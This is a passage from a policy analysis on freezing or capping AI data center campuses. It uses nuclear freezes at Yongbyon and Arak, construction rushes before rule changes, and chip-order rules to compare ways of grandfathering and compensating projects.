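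That October, American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb that used none of the frozen buildings. KEDO stopped oil shipments from December. By the end of that month North Korea had removed the seals and cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and by late February 2003 it was running the small reactor again. Its engineers also extracted plutonium from the stored fuel rods, and the country tested its first bomb in 2006.

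North Korea, however, never completed the two unfinished reactors, though its officials later talked of resuming construction. The 50 MW reactor had been perhaps a year from completion when work stopped in 1994. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, drove past it in January 2004 and told the US Senate that its concrete was cracked, its steel badly corroded and the building apparently deserted. Eight years without maintenance had done more to prevent the two reactors' completion than any clause in the agreement. KEDO also left its own reactors unfinished. The consortium suspended work in 2003 and gave up in 2006, after spending about $1.5 billion on a project that was roughly a third complete.

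### Arak and its list of barred work

Iran began building a heavy-water research reactor near Arak in 2004. The reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year, and by 2013 Iran hoped to start it up within about a year. Foreign governments were in a hurry because an air strike on the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material.

Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) reached an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, on November 24, 2013. It was to last six months and be renewable by mutual agreement, with a joint commission overseeing it and the IAEA verifying the nuclear steps, according to Iran Watch, a site that tracks Iran's weapons programs. The text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*, left the reactor's future to the final deal, which was to "fully resolve" concerns about the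 reactor.

In the meantime Iran promised to make no further advances at the reactor, and a footnote defined what that meant. The copy published by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, lists each barred task, and most have a rough equivalent in a data center:

| Barred at Arak during the interim deal | Rough equivalent for an AI building |
|---|---|
| Commissioning the reactor | Energizing the building |
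| Moving fuel or heavy water to the site | Delivering chips or coolant |
| Testing more fuel | Test runs on new racks |
| Producing more fuel for the reactor | Making more chips for the building |
| Installing remaining components | Fitting racks, chillers and transformers |

The list did not mention roads, walls or concrete. Three days after the signing, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told parliament that Iran would install nothing new and produce no new fuel at Arak, but that construction would continue. Critics of the deal took this as proof that Iran was already evading it. The US State Department replied that Iran could do no work on the reactor itself, though roads and some other building work might be acceptable. The two governments' positions were close, since both could cite the same footnote.

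A more serious gap was that the list barred Iran from installing components but not from making or buying them and storing them until the deal ended. In December 2014 Foreign Policy reported that American officials had told a United Nations sanctions panel that Iran was still trying to buy parts for Arak abroad. The interim deal did not mention such purchases, though UN sanctions barred them.

The freeze itself held. Inspectors visited Arak about once a month and found no forbidden work, and the governments extended the six-month deal until it had lasted two years.

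In the final deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* of July 2015, Iran agreed to rebuild Arak as a smaller reactor that would run on low-enriched fuel at no more than half the original power and would not produce weapons-grade plutonium in normal operation. Iran would ship the spent fuel abroad. A design *Attachment* (2015) makes it a first principle to reuse as much of the existing infrastructure as possible, so Iran kept the building and much of its equipment.

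Iran could not keep the reactor's core vessel, the tank that holds the fuel channels. Workers removed it in January 2016 and filled its openings with concrete, and the IAEA confirmed that it was unusable. Iran received its main sanctions relief only after inspectors verified this and its other steps.

The vessel was somewhat easier to replace than it looked. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said Iran had secretly bought spares for the tubes it had filled with concrete. By then the United States had left the deal. The reactor had never run when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

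### Writing a freeze for an AI campus

An order that simply banned construction would leave officials arguing about every delivery and repair. The Arak footnote avoided most of these disputes by banning a few steps the reactor needed in order to work. For an AI data center, the equivalent steps are delivering chips, installing racks and turning on the power. Inspectors could check for all three, and crews could still keep out the rain, test the fire alarms and maintain the transformers.

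A list of banned work as short as Arak's would allow too much at D, however. Crews could turn D's foundations into a finished shell during the talks, and D would leave the freeze about as close to running as C. This mattered less at Arak because the building was already up. A drafter could add new floors and roofs to the list, but that would leave some buildings open to the weather. Alternatively, the drafter could allow the work on the understanding that it earns no protection in the final terms. This wastes less, but developers would later argue that they had relied on the permission.

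Inspection should be fairly easy. An empty shell draws little electricity, so a meter on its power line and a monthly visit would reveal most cheating. Checking that a company has not moved its plans to another site is harder. The North Korean freeze collapsed over uranium enrichment even though the reactors it covered had stayed idle, and a freeze that covered only named campuses could fail in the same way if a developer started building elsewhere.

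The party that stopped work received compensation in both nuclear freezes. Iran's relief in the first six months included $4.2 billion of its own restricted oil money, released in installments, so it would have lost the remaining installments if it had broken the deal halfway. Under the takings cases described earlier, a government can order its own developers to stop without compensating them, at least for a few months. Compensation would still make owners somewhat more cooperative. At the earlier estimate of $1.1 billion for each year of delay, a six-month freeze would cost C's owner about $550 million. If the freeze lasted as long as the one at Arak, the loss would be about $2.2 billion, nearly the whole cost of C without its chips. A government that expects long talks and plans to compensate owners might do better to buy some buildings at the start.

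People who want a strict cap object that a freeze preserves the option to finish. They are right about C, whose owner could restart within months and would have good reason to drag out the talks and lobby for an exemption. But the objection applies almost as well to a permanent ban that leaves the shells standing, such as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Only dismantling a facility, or physically disabling it as was done with concrete at Arak, removes the option, and even at Arak, Iran had spare parts.

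The North Korean case suggests that frozen projects become harder to finish over time. The small, finished reactor was running again within about two months of the inspectors' departure, while the two half-built ones were never completed. An empty data center should hold up better over eight years than those reactors did, but its power connection might go to another customer and its cooling might not suit newer chips. D would probably lose more from a long freeze than C. Developers can fairly complain that a freeze meant to leave the outcome open will in practice hurt the least finished projects.

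The rule that applies if the freeze ends without an agreement probably matters more than the freeze's length. Local moratoria usually expire on a fixed date and bring back the old rules, which gives developers a reason to wait. A draft ordinance in Savannah includes an "automatic sunset" of this kind. A facility cap could instead apply the strict rule to any building without an agreement by the deadline, so that C's owner would need an agreement as much as the government did. Legislators would then have less reason to settle, and owners would want some guarantee that officials would negotiate seriously.

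No such default can bind a government that is willing to walk out of an agreement between countries, so the freeze has to make leaving slow. In 2003, North Korea's quickest source of plutonium was the 8,000 fuel rods at Yongbyon. They had stayed there throughout the freeze because the agreement put off shipping them abroad until the new reactors were well advanced. The equivalent on the invented campus would be a warehouse of uninstalled chips next to B and C. Moving those chips at the start of the freeze to sites under the cap would cost their owner much less than leaving them idle and would add months to any attempt to restart.

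## How large a rush to build each rule sets off

Any rule that exempts a building for reaching a certain stage by a cut-off date gives developers a reason to reach that stage sooner. How many of them hurry depends largely on how much it costs to get there, which varies widely across the four views.

### When hurrying pays

Let p be the chance that a cap comes and would stop the building, V the profit from being allowed to finish it anyway, and K the extra cost of completing the qualifying step in time. K includes overtime, premium prices and the risk of committing to a poor site, but not money the developer would have spent in any case. Hurrying pays when

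p × V > K

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) derives nearly the same condition for forest owners who feared that a protected bird would settle on their land. Here, p is the chance that the birds arrive times the chance that officials find them, and K is the loss from cutting trees too early.

Some invented numbers show how much the qualifying step matters. Suppose developers are planning 100 buildings that a cap would forbid, and V rises in even steps from $10 million for the weakest project to $1 billion for the best. Filing an application early costs $4 million. Pouring foundations early costs an extra $50 million, and finishing a building early an extra $300 million. The number of developers who hurry would be:

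| Qualifying step | Extra cost | 5% chance of a cap | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File an application | $4 million | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Pour foundations | $50 million | 0 | 75 | 90 |
| Finish the building | $300 million | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The cheaper the step a rule requires, the larger the rush and the earlier it starts. The owner of the best project would file at a 0.4 percent chance of a cap, but would not race to finish until the chance passed 30 percent.

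These are counts of developers, and they overstate the difference in what gets built. An early filing adds computing power only if the developer later builds, while a data center finished early is already running when the cap takes effect.

V depends on what else the developer could do. A size cap still allows smaller sites, so V under a cap is only the extra profit from building one big campus instead of several smaller ones. Under a general ban like the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, V would be close to the building's whole profit, so a ban would set off a bigger rush than a cap with the same exemptions.

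Developers already have grounds for thinking that p is more than negligible. An August 2026 alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, counted moratorium bills in at least 15 states and in both chambers of Congress. SemiAnalysis found that the largest cloud companies have never started so much construction at once. Either a rush to build or a boom in demand for AI could explain this, and the amount of construction alone isn't enough to tell which.

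The condition leaves out time, which can matter more than money. Suppose a government gives five months' notice of the 400 MW cap on the invented campus. Under the strict rule, the developer has just enough time to switch on C, whose roof is finished, and the campus stops growing at 600 MW. Under the rule that protects physical work, the developer has five months to get a permit for E and pour its foundations, which would raise the final size from 800 to 1,000 MW. Under the filing rule, E is already protected, so the developer applies to build two more buildings, F and G, on the next lot.

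### Whether compensation makes the rush worse

Paying owners whose buildings a cap stops can add to the rush to build. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro argued in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that an owner who expects the government to pay full value for whatever stands on the land builds too much, because the owner has no reason to consider the chance of losing it.

Suppose a building costs $2.4 billion without chips and would be worth $3 billion if it could open, but there is a 30 percent chance that a cap will make it worthless. Its average return is $2.1 billion, so a developer who bears the risk does not build it. If the government promises to refund the cost of a building blocked by the cap, the average return rises to $2.82 billion and the developer goes ahead. The public then has a 30 percent chance of paying $2.4 billion for a building that was not worth starting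 given the risk.

Louis Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) extended the argument to nearly every change in the law, and to grandfathering as well as compensation. Both act like insurance against new rules, which weakens the incentive to prepare for them. Nobody compensates a company when demand for its product collapses, and Kaplow saw little reason to treat the risk of a new law differently. On this view, exempting a half-built campus is worse than compensating its owner, because both protect the owner from the loss but an exemption also lets the campus operate.

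Economists have replied that the 1984 model assumes a government that acts only when the benefit justifies the loss. Officials who never pay compensation may regulate carelessly, and William Fischel and Perry Shapiro later found that when a majority sets the rules for a minority, the best level of compensation lies somewhere between nothing and full value. Economists have also replied that owners often cannot buy insurance against regulation. This objection is strong for a family whose savings are in one plot of land but weak for Microsoft or Oracle, whose shareholders can spread the risk themselves.

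A third reply is that in the 1984 model, nothing the owner builds changes the chance that the government will act, but under grandfathering, which spares started buildings, starting to build does change it. Lueck and Michael cite a model by Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson in which owners who expect no compensation build too early. They also note that paying landowners who host a protected species would make waiting more attractive. In the condition above, paying unprotected owners lowers V.

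Compensation therefore encourages overbuilding if the rule stops every project, but discourages a race to build if the rule exempts projects that are further along. A government could get most of the benefit of both by refunding only what owners had spent before anyone expected a cap, so that no owner could raise the payment by building more. This works best with the strict rule, because if the law also exempted started buildings, E's owner, who has almost nothing to refund, would still gain by pouring concrete.

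### Trees, apartments and solar farms

The best-designed study of such a rush is about timber. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old southern pines. Under federal guidelines from 1985, a private landowner with a colony had to leave 60 to 300 acres of forest around it, which could mean losing $30,000 to $200,000 of timber per colony. Owners without woodpeckers could log freely, so an owner near a colony had a reason to cut before the birds arrived. The National Association of Home Builders called this the "scorched earth" technique in a 1996 guide.

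Lueck and Michael counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, which the Forest Service had surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They compared logging on plots with many and few colonies nearby, allowing for the trees' age, value and species and the type of owner. A 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 percent chance of being cut between the surveys. With 171 colonies, the average for the area where the birds were most common, the chance was 50.9 percent. Plots with more colonies within five miles were also more likely to be cut, but that result was not statistically significant, perhaps because the law already barred logging on some of those plots.

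Landowners cut an estimated 5,090 to 15,144 extra acres, enough for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. That was no more than 1.6 percent of the suitable pine forest in the region, though about 5 percent in the area with the most birds. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004) also found that owners near woodpeckers were more likely to cut, and to clear-cut. But Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early cutting in data from the 1990s. The government had eased the rules by then, and from 1995 it promised no further restrictions to owners who protected their existing birds, which may explain the change.

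A rush of 7 percentage points is small, given that cutting early cost commercial growers little. The most profitable harvest age for southern pine falls in a narrow range, 30 to 35 years. Most owners probably thought a woodpecker was unlikely to arrive, or never thought about it. The study is good evidence that people act on the mere possibility of a rule, but the size of this rush is a poor guide to how the owners of campuses would respond, since they are a few dozen companies with lawyers who follow legislation closely. Rushes can be far bigger when a rule is imminent. Lueck and Michael mention that North Carolina landowners drained 15 to 20 times a normal year's acreage of wetland within a few months in 1999, after the state proposed stricter rules.

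A property tax break for New York City apartment buildings, called 421-a, was to lapse on June 15, 2022, and a project had to start construction by then to keep it. A cap on facility size might well use the same test. According to the NYC Department of City Planning's *New Housing Permits in the First Half of 2022* (2022), the city issued permits for about 58,600 homes in those six months, nearly as many as in all of 2015, when an earlier version of the tax break was expiring. *State of the City 2022*, from New York University's Furman Center, which studies housing, gives 60,147 units in larger buildings for the first half of the year, 24,058 of them in May, and 7,481 for the second half. Connect CRE's *NYC Multifamily Filings Take Steep Dive After Loss of 421-a Tax Break* (2023) reports that developers had filed 411 applications for residential foundations by June and that filings then dropped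 sharply.

The eightfold gap between the two halves of 2022 exaggerates the extra building, because many developers moved up projects they would have begun that autumn or the next year. But much of the housing did get built, since foundations are expensive and developers who pour them usually intend to build. Furman Center's *State of the City’s Housing Stock* credits the 2022 rush for the 34,049 homes completed in 2024, the most since at least 2010.

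A New York developer who missed the date for the tax break could still build and pay more tax, but an AI developer who missed the cut-off for a facility cap could not open a building above it. Data center campuses also take longer to start than apartment blocks, so the same few months' warning would lead to fewer foundations.

US solar and wind farms are the closest match in industry and equipment. A law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 ended tax credits worth 30 percent or more of a project's cost, except for projects that began construction within a year or were running by the end of 2027. Developers who began in time got four calendar years to finish. Pierce's *The state of safe harboring*, an analysis for the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, estimates that developers secured the credits for 216 to 240 GW of large solar farms between mid-2024 and the deadline. The country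 adds about 44 GW of solar a year, according to the trade association SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026), so developers secured credits for roughly five years of building. The rush was much smaller for wind, at about 16 GW.

Most of that rush happened before the law passed. *Solar and wind try to navigate Trump's obstacle course for tax credits* (St. John, 2026) reports Wood Mackenzie's figure that 61 percent of the solar capacity had qualified before July 2025, and about 85 percent before December. Large developers "raced to safe-harbor as much as they could," a tax-credit executive told St. John, and some had secured 10 to 15 GW each. The low cost of qualifying helped, since a developer could do so by spending 5 percent of the project's cost until the government tightened the test in summer 2025.

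Completed solar capacity barely responded. In its report, SEIA expects additions to stay flat through 2031 because permits and grid connections limit them, although installations in the second quarter of 2026 were 45 percent above a year earlier. AI developers depend on the same utilities and buy the same big transformers, so a rush to start campuses would probably look similar, with several years of projects reserved but little change at first in what opens.

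The size of the solar rush is a weaker guide to how many AI data centers companies would rush to start. A 200 MW solar farm costs about $200 million at SEIA's prices, compared with $7.6 billion for an AI building of the same power, so far fewer companies could start five years' worth of AI campuses on speculation.

### Data center filings in Virginia and Texas

Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else, and two of its counties have recently made them harder to get approved. Until then, a developer on suitable land could build "by right," which required approval from county staff but no vote by elected supervisors.

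Loudoun County ended by-right use for data centers on March 18, 2025. *Loudoun County supervisors shake up data center regulations* (Janney, 2025) reports that the board protected 24 applications that were already in place on February 12, the night of its public hearing, and whose sites were more than 500 feet from homes. One supervisor moved to set the cut-off at March 18, but only one other supported the motion. *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* (McGuireWoods, 2025) adds that developers had to pursue the protected applications diligently and could not increase a building's floor area by more than 5 percent. The 24 applications do not measure a rush, since some developers would have filed regardless. The earlier cut-off did remove any reward for filing in the last five weeks before the rule changed.

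The protection had no end date. In September 2026 supervisors considered a resolution to add one for 23 of the protected projects. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* reports that they put off the decision to get legal advice, while supporters of the industry warned of a court fight.

Prince William County, next door, gave developers much more time. Its supervisors began the process of ending by-right approval on March 3, 2026, and voted 8 to 0 for the change on September 22. In April, the law firm Venable told developers in *Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development* (2026) that they "should act now to evaluate and protect their development rights." According to the county's summary, *Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District (DCOZOD)* (2026), landowners in the special data center zone can stay in it if county staff accept a pending application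 for a quality check by December 21, 90 days after the vote.

In late October, residents campaigning for a pause said they had tracked applications for more than 10 million square feet of data centers and substations since a planning commission meeting held after the vote, at most about five weeks earlier (Potomac Local News, *Gainesville residents seek 12-month data center pause*, 2026). By comparison, Loudoun had about 46 million square feet built or permitted in early 2025, after decades of construction. On November 19 another developer, TA Realty, filed to rezone land for three data centers and a 300 MW substation (Potomac Local News, *Three data centers proposed west of Manassas*, 2026). The timing suggests a rush, but the campaigners favor a pause and gave no figure for an ordinary period of the same length. TA Realty may also have had other reasons for filing then.

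Although these filings come from the data center industry, they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a national cap. A developer who misses a date in Prince William can go to another county, so V is small. Under a national cap, developers would have no other county to go to, so they would spend more to qualify.

The Texas grid is the clearest example of a nearly free step. Until this year, companies could join the line for a connection just by filling out an information form, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Requests rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). By mid-2026 they had passed 438 GW, nearly 90 percent of it for data centers, according to *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) from ERCOT, the state's grid operator.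 The most power Texas has ever used at once is about 85.5 GW. An unofficial tracker built from ERCOT's slides, lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, puts the amount running in March at 3.9 GW.

Those companies wanted a place in line and faced no cap. The Texas figures therefore show how many projects a cheap step attracts, but not how many more it would attract if companies were about to lose the right to build.

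### Rushes between governments

Governments also rush to act before a limit takes effect, sometimes even a limit they negotiated themselves. On August 22, 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop nuclear tests for a year from October 31 if the Soviet Union did the same. In the ten weeks before that date, American crews set off 40 devices, 37 in Nevada and three high above the South Atlantic. They had set off 32 in all of 1957. About half of the Nevada shots were safety experiments, and the laboratories had probably already planned some of the series. The Soviet Union, which had paused its own tests in March, resumed on September 30 and fired its last two on November 1 and 3, after the moratorium had begun.

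A longer gap came in the 1970s. Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty on July 3, 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the limit took effect only on March 31, 1976, almost 21 months later. Both countries used the time for large tests. According to yield ranges the US government later published, the United States set off five tests above 200 kilotons between February 12 and March 17, 1976, after several more in 1975. The Soviet Union set off some very large ones on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

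Nuclear laboratories already had designs and test sites and needed only weeks or months to prepare each test, so these rushes don't show how quickly developers could build data center campuses. But the choice of dates matters for campuses too. Building 1 at Abilene went from bare ground to running in 16 months, so a treaty that capped campuses from a date 21 months after signature would leave enough time to build a site that did not exist at signing.

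Chips are easier to rush than buildings because a buyer needs only money and a willing seller. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded by selling slower versions that stayed within the limits. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, fearing tighter rules, had ordered $1 billion of these chips for delivery that year and $4 billion for 2024. The government announced tighter rules on October 17, to take effect 30 days later, but then told Nvidia to apply them to its main chips at once, which blocked much of the 2024 order.

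It happened again in 2025 with the H20, another chip designed for China. Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year. In April, without notice, the US government began requiring licenses to export the chip. Nvidia had delivered $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

These purchases are the best evidence for what would happen if a chip order were the qualifying step, because the product and some of the buyers' motives would be the same. Orders jumped within months, and deliveries lagged far behind. The Chinese buyers benefited only from the chips that had arrived, whereas a rule that protected orders would cover the whole $16 billion.

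### What would slow an AI developer down

Four things limit how quickly a developer can bring a large AI building into service, but most of them have little effect on how quickly the developer can start construction.

The Carnegie paper estimates that a typical large US project takes 24 months to build, and even the fastest sites in Epoch AI's records took about a year. With less than a year's notice, only buildings already well under way could be running when the limit takes effect.

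Getting power often takes longer. Delivery of a high-voltage transformer takes two to four years, according to Pierce. A developer who has not ordered one by the time a cap is announced will probably not get one before the cap takes effect, unless another project sells its place in line. The solar rush may have lengthened the wait, since developers began buying custom transformers to prove that they had started construction. In Texas, the same tracker shows that utilities had approval in March to energize about 9 GW, roughly 2 percent of what companies had requested. A developer can avoid the grid by burning gas on site, but that requires turbines and an air permit, and Texas has stopped issuing air permits to data centers.

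Chip output limits how much data center capacity the whole industry can equip. Nvidia's data center sales for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 were roughly $190 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, that would equip a little over 6 GW worldwide. Sales have grown since, and Google and Amazon have their own chips. But SemiAnalysis counts 60 GW of data centers under construction, and if all of it were for AI, equipping it would take about three years even at three times that annual rate.

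A strict rule would set off only a small rush, because a data center would have to be switched on to qualify, and developers can hurry only the buildings that already have a roof, a power connection and chips on the way. They would rush to finish a few of these, and there would be some arguments about whether a hastily wired site was really running, like the one over whether the battleship Mutsu was complete.

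Shortages of chips and transformers do almost nothing to stop a rush to pour foundations, which takes a permit, a crew and concrete. If developers poured foundations for 30 GW of data centers in the months before a cut-off, the shortages would spread the openings over several years, but every facility would be above the cap and legal. Permits are the main constraint on pouring foundations. S&P Global's *Permitting obstacles impede renewables rush ahead of US tax credit deadlines* (2026) found that federal, state and local permits were holding up many wind and solar developers who wanted to break ground in time.

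An executive at a renewable energy company predicted in Canary Media's *Wind and solar developers face a year of hard calls* (2025) that the rush for equipment would crowd out developers with less money. Because equipment is scarce, a rush among AI developers would favor the companies that already have transformers and chip contracts, which are mostly the ones building the largest campuses.

### Four ways to shrink it

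A limit sets off the smallest rush when it comes as a surprise, which is easier to achieve by executive action. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) reports that Montgomery County, Maryland, paused new data center permit applications for six months by executive order in June 2026, leaving developers no final week in which to file. The county council then took up a bill to extend the pause to 18 months and cap the size of facilities. Developers in Loudoun County, by contrast, had months of warning before its latest pause. A supervisor proposed it in July, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026), and the board voted in November to delay approvals, according to Cornfield's *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (2026). Congress could hardly surprise anyone with a facility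 cap, since the debate would last months at least.

A cap could instead be backdated to apply from a date before it passes. Loudoun used the date of its hearing in 2025, and tax bills in Congress often apply from the day of their introduction or of a committee vote. Developers would then gain nothing by acting in response to the bill, but the solar figures suggest that many would have acted earlier because they expected one. Moving the date further back would catch more of them, but it would also stop people who had begun in good faith before any proposal existed.

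In the model, requiring a costlier step reduces the rush more than anything else does, but the evidence from outside the model is mixed. New York's foundation requirement led developers to build homes, while the Texas form led mostly to projects that existed only on paper. Texas responded by limiting the first group it would study under its new process to projects with land and financing. The solar case is harder to interpret. The government announced its stricter test in August 2025, but developers still secured another 52 to 58 GW between July and the end of November. Some of them used the old test before it closed on September 2, and a federal judge struck down the change the following June. Tightening the requirement halfway through a rush is probably too late, since the people most eager to hurry have already done so.

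A deadline for finishing construction does not reduce how many projects start, but it limits how many benefit. New York gave its 2022 projects four years. The planning department noted that 80 to 90 percent of projects normally finish in that time, so under normal conditions the deadline would have excluded few. The department expected high interest rates and a shortage of builders to lower that share, and in 2024 the state extended the deadline by five years. Loudoun had less success when it tried to add an expiration date 18 months after protecting its projects. Legislators should set the deadline in the original law and assume that developers will lobby to extend it. A ceiling on how much each company may have under construction, a numerical version of SALT II's normal-schedule clause, would make the deadline easier to keep because fewer projects would compete for the same transformers.

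| View | What builders would hurry | What limits the hurry | Remedies most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all work above the cap | Switching on buildings that are nearly finished | Build time, transformers, grid connections and chip deliveries | Short notice, and a definition of "energized" fixed in advance |
| Let started buildings be finished | Pouring foundations, including for buildings with no customer yet | Local permits and construction crews | A backdated cut-off, a costlier step such as a finished shell, and a deadline for finishing |
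| Protect projects that have filed | Applications, many of them for sites nobody may ever build | Very little, apart from the time it takes to complete the paperwork | A backdated cut-off, large refundable deposits, and applications that expire |
| Freeze first and settle terms later | Any work before the freeze that might strengthen a claim, then buying and storing chips and parts during the talks | Chip deliveries, and how little warning builders get | A freeze that begins the day officials announce it, with no credit for work or purchases after that day |

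## Whether to count chips that are ordered but not delivered

Ordering chips is one of the quickest steps a developer can take before a cut-off date, and a site can't compute without them. Building C on the invented campus, for example, will compute nothing until its racks arrive. Companies order chips far ahead, sometimes before they have a building to put them in, as E's developer has. Protecting a project because its chips are on order would allow E's developer to build on an empty lot, but refusing that protection could leave the owner with $10.4 billion of chips for C and E and no room for them on the campus.

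### How much is on order

Chip makers rarely publish their customers' orders, but they report what they have promised to pay others, which shows how far ahead they are planning. Nvidia, the largest, had data center sales of $107.6 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts its commitments by then at $390 billion, which appears to be the part owed to suppliers in a $540 billion total that also includes promises to customers. GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* gives $279 billion for supply and capacity three months earlier, and Fortune (2026) reported $95.2 billion at the start of the year.

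This money will buy wafers, memory and factory time. Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its prices, so $390 billion of supplies could become products worth roughly $1.5 trillion. At $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, Epoch AI's figure, that would equip about 50 GW. The estimate is rough because some of the money reserves factory space and Nvidia has yet to order other parts it will need.

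Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. At the power per H100-equivalent it uses for OpenAI's data centers, those in operation would need about 13 to 18 GW. Even if the amount in operation has since doubled, Nvidia alone has probably lined up supplies for more AI hardware than the whole world is running.

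The orders also extend well past any likely cut-off date. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers that reserve capacity through 2028. Many of the buildings that will hold those chips have no foundations yet.

Buyers disclose less, and what they announce is often not as firm as an order. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, but two months later Nvidia told investors it could not be sure of a final agreement. OpenAI's October 2025 deal with the chip maker AMD was for 6 GW over several years, with only the first gigawatt due in 2026. A regulator who asked what OpenAI had "on order" that autumn could have received answers that differed by many gigawatts.

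### Four ways to count

Officials could protect only the chips that technicians have installed by the cut-off date, or also those that have been delivered. They could protect every binding order. Or they could give no credit for chips at all and follow each one from the factory to make sure it ends up at a permitted site. If nothing except chips can earn protection, the invented campus under its 400 MW cap comes out like this:

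| What counts on the cut-off date | Building B | Building C | Building E | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Finished, since it fits under the cap | Stopped | Stopped | 400 MW |
| Delivered chips | Finished | Stopped, unless its chips arrive in time | Stopped | 400 MW, or 600 MW if C's chips arrive |
| Binding orders | Finished | Finished | Built from nothing | 800 MW |
| None, with every chip tracked | Finished | Stopped, and its chips go elsewhere | Stopped, and its chips go elsewhere | 400 MW |

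B does equally well under every rule because the cap leaves room for it, though that would change if the cap were 300 MW.

The installed and delivered rules differ only for chips that have arrived but are not yet running, and there are many of those. Epoch AI's estimate implies that 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents, a fifth to two-fifths of all those sold, were in that position at the end of 2025. Zitron (2026), a persistent critic of the AI boom, says in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that more than $200 billion of AI chips are in warehouses. That is about what Nvidia's data center business sold in its last two quarters, so it would require an average delay of around six months between sale and use. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cut its installation time from about three months to a matter of weeks during 2025, so Zitron's figure looks high unless many buyers are waiting for power.

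A rule that counts delivered chips also has to specify where they must be delivered. Nvidia may book a sale when the chips reach the company that assembles the servers, well before the data center's owner has them. If a regulator accepted delivery to any warehouse the owner controls, E's developer could store 200 MW of racks in another state and claim protection for an empty lot. Requiring delivery to the building itself would prevent this, since E has no building. C's owner would still have an incentive to fill the finished shell with unopened crates in the last week before the limit takes effect.

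### When a signed contract is enough

Under the US Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit to build a large source of pollution, such as a power plant, and its obligations can depend on whether construction had "commenced" by a certain date. A project has commenced if the owner holds all the necessary permits and has either begun continuous work on site or signed binding construction contracts that it could not cancel or change "without substantial loss." The Environmental Protection Agency has generally treated a loss above 10 percent of total project cost as substantial and judged smaller losses case by case.

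E would fail this test because its developer has only applied for permits. Even with permits, the developer might lose too little by canceling the chip order. Ten percent of E's $7.6 billion cost is $760 million, or about 15 percent of the price of its chips. If the developer could cancel by giving up a 10 percent deposit on the chips, it would lose only $520 million. The law also requires a contract to build the plant, and an order for equipment that could go to any site is weaker evidence of such a commitment. A federal appeals court read the requirement strictly in *Sierra Club v. Franklin County Power of Illinois* (2008). It held that a coal plant developer's permit had lapsed, rejecting the argument that its construction contract was a firm enough commitment.

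Another federal rule already uses order dates for equipment at nearly every data center. Emission standards for stationary diesel engines, the kind in most backup generators, treat construction as beginning when the owner orders the engine. The first version covered engines ordered after July 11, 2005, the day the government published its proposal, and built after April 1, 2006. A buyer who had ordered by the July date kept the older, looser standard however late the engine arrived. The final rule came a year after the proposal, but nobody could get an exemption by ordering in the meantime. A facility cap that counted chip orders could likewise accept only those signed before officials published a draft.

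The 5 percent test that let solar and wind developers keep their tax credits required them to spend money, not just sign a contract. They generally had to expect delivery within three and a half months of payment, and then had to make continuous progress on the project. Many bought panels in bulk, stored them and decided later which project would use them. In August 2025 the Treasury withdrew this option for wind farms and for all but small solar projects, after an executive order directed it to prevent developers from artificially speeding up their eligibility.

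Meeting the 5 percent test for E would cost $380 million, which buys about 15 MW of chips. One modest delivery to a warehouse would therefore be enough for a 200 MW building to count as under construction. The alternative tax test, which required physical work, was stricter about equipment. It counted work in a supplier's factory under a binding contract, but excluded goods that the supplier normally keeps in stock. A custom transformer would therefore count and a standard Nvidia rack probably would not, although a chip that Google or Amazon had designed for its own use might.

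Export controls give undelivered orders the narrowest protection. When the US Commerce Department tightens them, it usually lets goods already aboard a carrier on the effective date continue to their destination if they are filling an actual order. The October 2022 chip rules had such a clause. After the US suddenly required licenses for H20 exports in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations it could no longer use, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the company's filings. Farm exports get broader protection under a law Congress passed after President Carter halted most grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980. The law generally protects exports already under contract if delivery is due within 270 days.

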